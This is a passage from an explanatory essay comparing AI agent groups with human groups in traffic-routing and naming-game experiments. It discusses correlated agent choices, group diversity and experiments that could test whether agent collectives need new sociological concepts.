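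The people in mixed groups noticed the empty road and used it. In all-human groups, people took the road named in the message about half the time, but with 15 agents present they took it 91% of the time. Someone who had studied people and agents separately, and assumed that neither would change their behavior, would have predicted much worse traffic than the mixed groups had. This is good evidence for Tsvetkova's position, but all-agent groups are still worth studying, since the researchers needed them to see what difference the people made.

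### What would count as a pattern with no human counterpart

The agents' traffic jam may not reflect a real difference between agents and people, because the human and all-agent groups played at different times and only the people earned money for short journeys. The jam also depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents moved in the same direction without getting stuck. The GPT-5.4 agents no longer got stuck when they reasoned before choosing, whereas GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck at its default setting even without the warning.

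An older idea, that groups need variety among their members, may still explain the jam. Some people usually followed the message and others usually avoided it, so their choices balanced out. The agents were copies of one model and reacted alike. Warning only 5 of the 20 agents, and giving the rest plain travel times, kept the average journey to 65 minutes.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of agents reacting alike. Nine agents each sent a job to one of two services, which together could complete eight. Groups did worse when all nine agents received the same random number than when each received a different one, although individual agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions. Suppose, for example, that service A can handle six jobs and B two, and each agent picks A 72% of the time. If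 the agents choose independently, the group completes 7.4 jobs on average. If all nine always choose alike, the average is 0.72 × 6 + 0.28 × 2 = 4.9. No record of one agent's choices would reveal the difference, so this result meets Bülbül's condition better than the naming game does.

Still, sociologists already know that people who think alike can harm themselves by acting alike. Agents may just be more alike than the members of any human group. Researchers could test this by mixing different models in one group and gradually increasing the variety. If the jams fade as the agents become about as varied as people, existing theory is enough, as long as it allows for more similarity than human groups have.

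The bias in the naming game is another candidate. Flint Ashery and colleagues think it may be specific to language models, but say it needs further testing on people. Researchers could have human groups choose between Q and M under the same rules, after checking that the players have no initial preference. If human groups also favour one letter, the bias is not specific to language models. If they don't, and the bias keeps appearing in new models and with new wordings, the case for a separate explanation becomes much stronger.

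A more decisive experiment would use something only agents can do. Halfway through a naming game, a researcher could replace half the group with copies of one agent, including its memory, and see which letter the group settles on. Using theories of human groups, the researcher could model the copies either as a committed minority or as people with identical experience, and each model would give a prediction. If groups consistently behaved in a way that neither model could reproduce with any parameter values, sociologists would need a new concept to explain it.
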